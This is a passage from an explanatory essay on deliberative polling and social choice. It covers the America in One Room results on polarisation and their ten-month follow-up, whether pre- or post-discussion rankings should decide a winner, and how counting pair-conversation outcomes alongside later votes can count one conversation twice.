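Both parties moved in the same direction in every row of this table and on 19 of the 26 polarised proposals in the full results, although some of those movements were tiny. The gap usually narrowed because one party moved farther than the other, rather than because the two moved towards each other. We would expect this if the same arguments persuaded people in both parties, but also if the briefing or the experts leaned one way. Comparing the results with the control group's doesn't show which explanation is right.

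Feelings towards the other party also became warmer, by about 14 degrees among Democrats and 15 among Republicans on a 100-degree scale, compared with the control group.

These results conflict with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation, the idea that discussion pushes people towards more extreme versions of what they already think. He argues that this happens because a like-minded group hears mostly arguments for one side, and because its members adjust their views to match those around them. Involve's *The impact of cognitive bias on deliberation* adds that strongly committed people find ways to make new evidence fit their existing views.

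Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reply that balanced briefings and mixed groups expose people to arguments from both sides, while private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. Their results support this for a carefully organised weekend. People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because they could move in only one direction, but the change was still significant compared with that of control group members who started at the same extremes. Sunstein's argument may still hold for ordinary conversations, and it fits the German finding that like-minded pairs became more extreme.

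The weekend also lasted far longer than a 15-minute conversation between two voters who disagree, and it included experts and a briefing. Its results are therefore no reason to expect such a conversation to change many minds.

### What lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months after the weekend. Participants' views on the polarised proposals had moved much of the way back to where they started. Compared with the control group, the weekend's effect on policy views seemed to have disappeared.

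Voting intentions, however, differed greatly. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. The raw gap also includes any difference between the groups from before the weekend, so discussion may not explain all of it.

They argue that the return to earlier views doesn't undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. They expect memories to fade once participants go back to their usual friends and news. This is reasonable if the organiser wants a recommendation, but less reassuring if the town is building a hospital that people will use for 40 years, since for most of that time they will hold the opinions they had before the weekend.

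NORC's *America in One Room* page describes a 2021 follow-up in which over 900 people discussed climate and energy online. Fishkin (2025) argued in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* that real-world deliberation can reduce polarisation and deepen public judgement. The Dallas data support the claim about polarisation for the days after the event, but much less for the following year.

Sahrani (2025) used the same data to test a model in which people move towards a weighted average of the views in their group. Only 247 participants had answered every question the model needed. For individuals, the model's predictions were worse than assuming that nobody would change their mind, so an organiser can't use it to estimate how the rest of the public would have reacted to the same discussions.

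### Which rankings to count

The organiser now has two rankings from each participant and has to decide which ones determine the winner.

| What counts | What this assumes about informed opinion | What this assumes about people who didn't take part |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings before discussion | People already know enough to say what they want | The random sample represents them as they are now |
| Rankings after discussion | Time, information and argument bring people closer to what they really want | They would have changed their minds in a similar way |
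| Both, added together | Both deserve weight, in some proportion | Their present views and their possible informed views can offset each other |

The earlier rankings are better for an old dispute in which people know the options and want different things. They are also safer if the organiser has reason to think that a dominant speaker or a one-sided briefing caused the changes. But using them discards whatever the participants learned. If the site for X floods every winter, for example, and hardly anyone knew, the earlier rankings reflect a mistake.

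The later rankings suit new or technical questions, such as the electricity policies in Texas. *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) identifies conditions under which debate followed by a vote is "truth-revealing". That is the right standard for a question about flooding, but it doesn't help much when no fact would settle the dispute.

Later rankings are a problem because they come from people who are no longer typical. Suppose 60% of a city prefers A, and so does 60% of the sample at first, but after talking, 60% of the sample prefers B. Electing B gives the city an option that most of its residents would vote against today. Critics such as Cristina Lafont consider a vote open to everyone more legitimate than a decision by a random sample. Residents may still accept B if they can see why the sample changed its mind, but it would be unwise to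 assume they will.

Adding the two sets of answers together is unfair because the organiser's choice of weights can decide the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 participants prefer A before the discussion and 45 do afterwards. With equal weights, A wins by 105 to 95, even though most participants now prefer B. If the later answers count double, the result is a tie at 150. No theorem like the one for the deliberation weight determines what the weights should be.

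It makes more sense to choose one set for the count in advance and publish the other alongside it. If the two sets produce different winners, the participants' reasons for changing their minds become important. Reasons that other people can check, such as a flood map, should go to the whole electorate before it votes. The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Sahrani describes, is designed for this. A random panel discusses a proposal and writes a brochure with the arguments for and against it, and then everybody votes. Panels have used this format in the United States and Finland.

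Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) prove in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice* that a set of requirements for making voting consistent with deliberation can't all be met at once. They argue that relaxing any of these requirements sacrifices a core democratic value.

### Counting one conversation twice

An organiser who also uses pairs has a third kind of data, the pair outcomes. If these come from the same conversations as the rankings people give after talking, counting both may count the same effect twice.

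Suppose Carol and Dan support Y as a pair because Dan has more at stake, and Carol also comes to prefer Y herself. At a deliberation weight of 1, the possible counts are:

| What the organiser counts | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Votes before the conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Votes before, plus the pair outcome | 1 | 2 |
| Votes after the conversation | 0 | 2 |
| Votes after, plus the pair outcome | 0 | 3 |

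The second row counts Dan's stronger preference once, and the third counts Carol's change of mind once. In the last row, the same conversation moves a vote from X to Y and then gives Y another point.

Polling voters again after they talk can change the winner. In the earlier example with 30 of 100 voters at A and 70 at B, A wins all 30 conversations but B still wins the contest by 70 points to 60. Suppose ten of the B supporters in these pairs then switch to A. B still wins the later votes alone, by 60 to 40, but adding the pair outcomes makes A the winner by 70 to 60. By the voters' original distances, A has 2.33 times the social cost of B, which is above the matching procedure's ceiling of 2.

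In one reading of the random choice model from *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, the pair outcome overlaps completely with the later votes. Carol and Dan each end up preferring Y with probability 0.8, and the pair outcome is the new opinion of one of them, picked at random. Their later votes average 1.6 for Y and 0.4 for X. The pair outcome adds an average of 0.8 points for Y and 0.2 for X, half of what their votes gave each option. Counting it adds no new information about the pair's preferences and gives people with a partner 1.5 times as much weight as people without one.

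An organiser who wants both informed opinions and pair outcomes should collect them in separate stages. Participants first attend the briefing, group discussions and expert sessions, then vote in a private ballot. The organiser then runs the matching procedure, using these ballots as the individual votes. If the pairs follow the averaging model, the guarantees of Munagala and colleagues apply to the views people held when they voted.

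The organiser still needs a rule that can handle cycles, even if the first stage makes every ranking single-peaked. In the earlier example with two voters at B and one at C, the rankings are single-peaked and B beats both other options on votes alone, but the ties that the pair outcomes create can complete a cycle.

The organiser should not count the answers to the private question asked after each pair's conversation. If the answers reveal something important that many voters didn't know, the organiser can hold a new ballot once everyone has heard it. New pairs should then talk, and their outcomes should replace the old ones.
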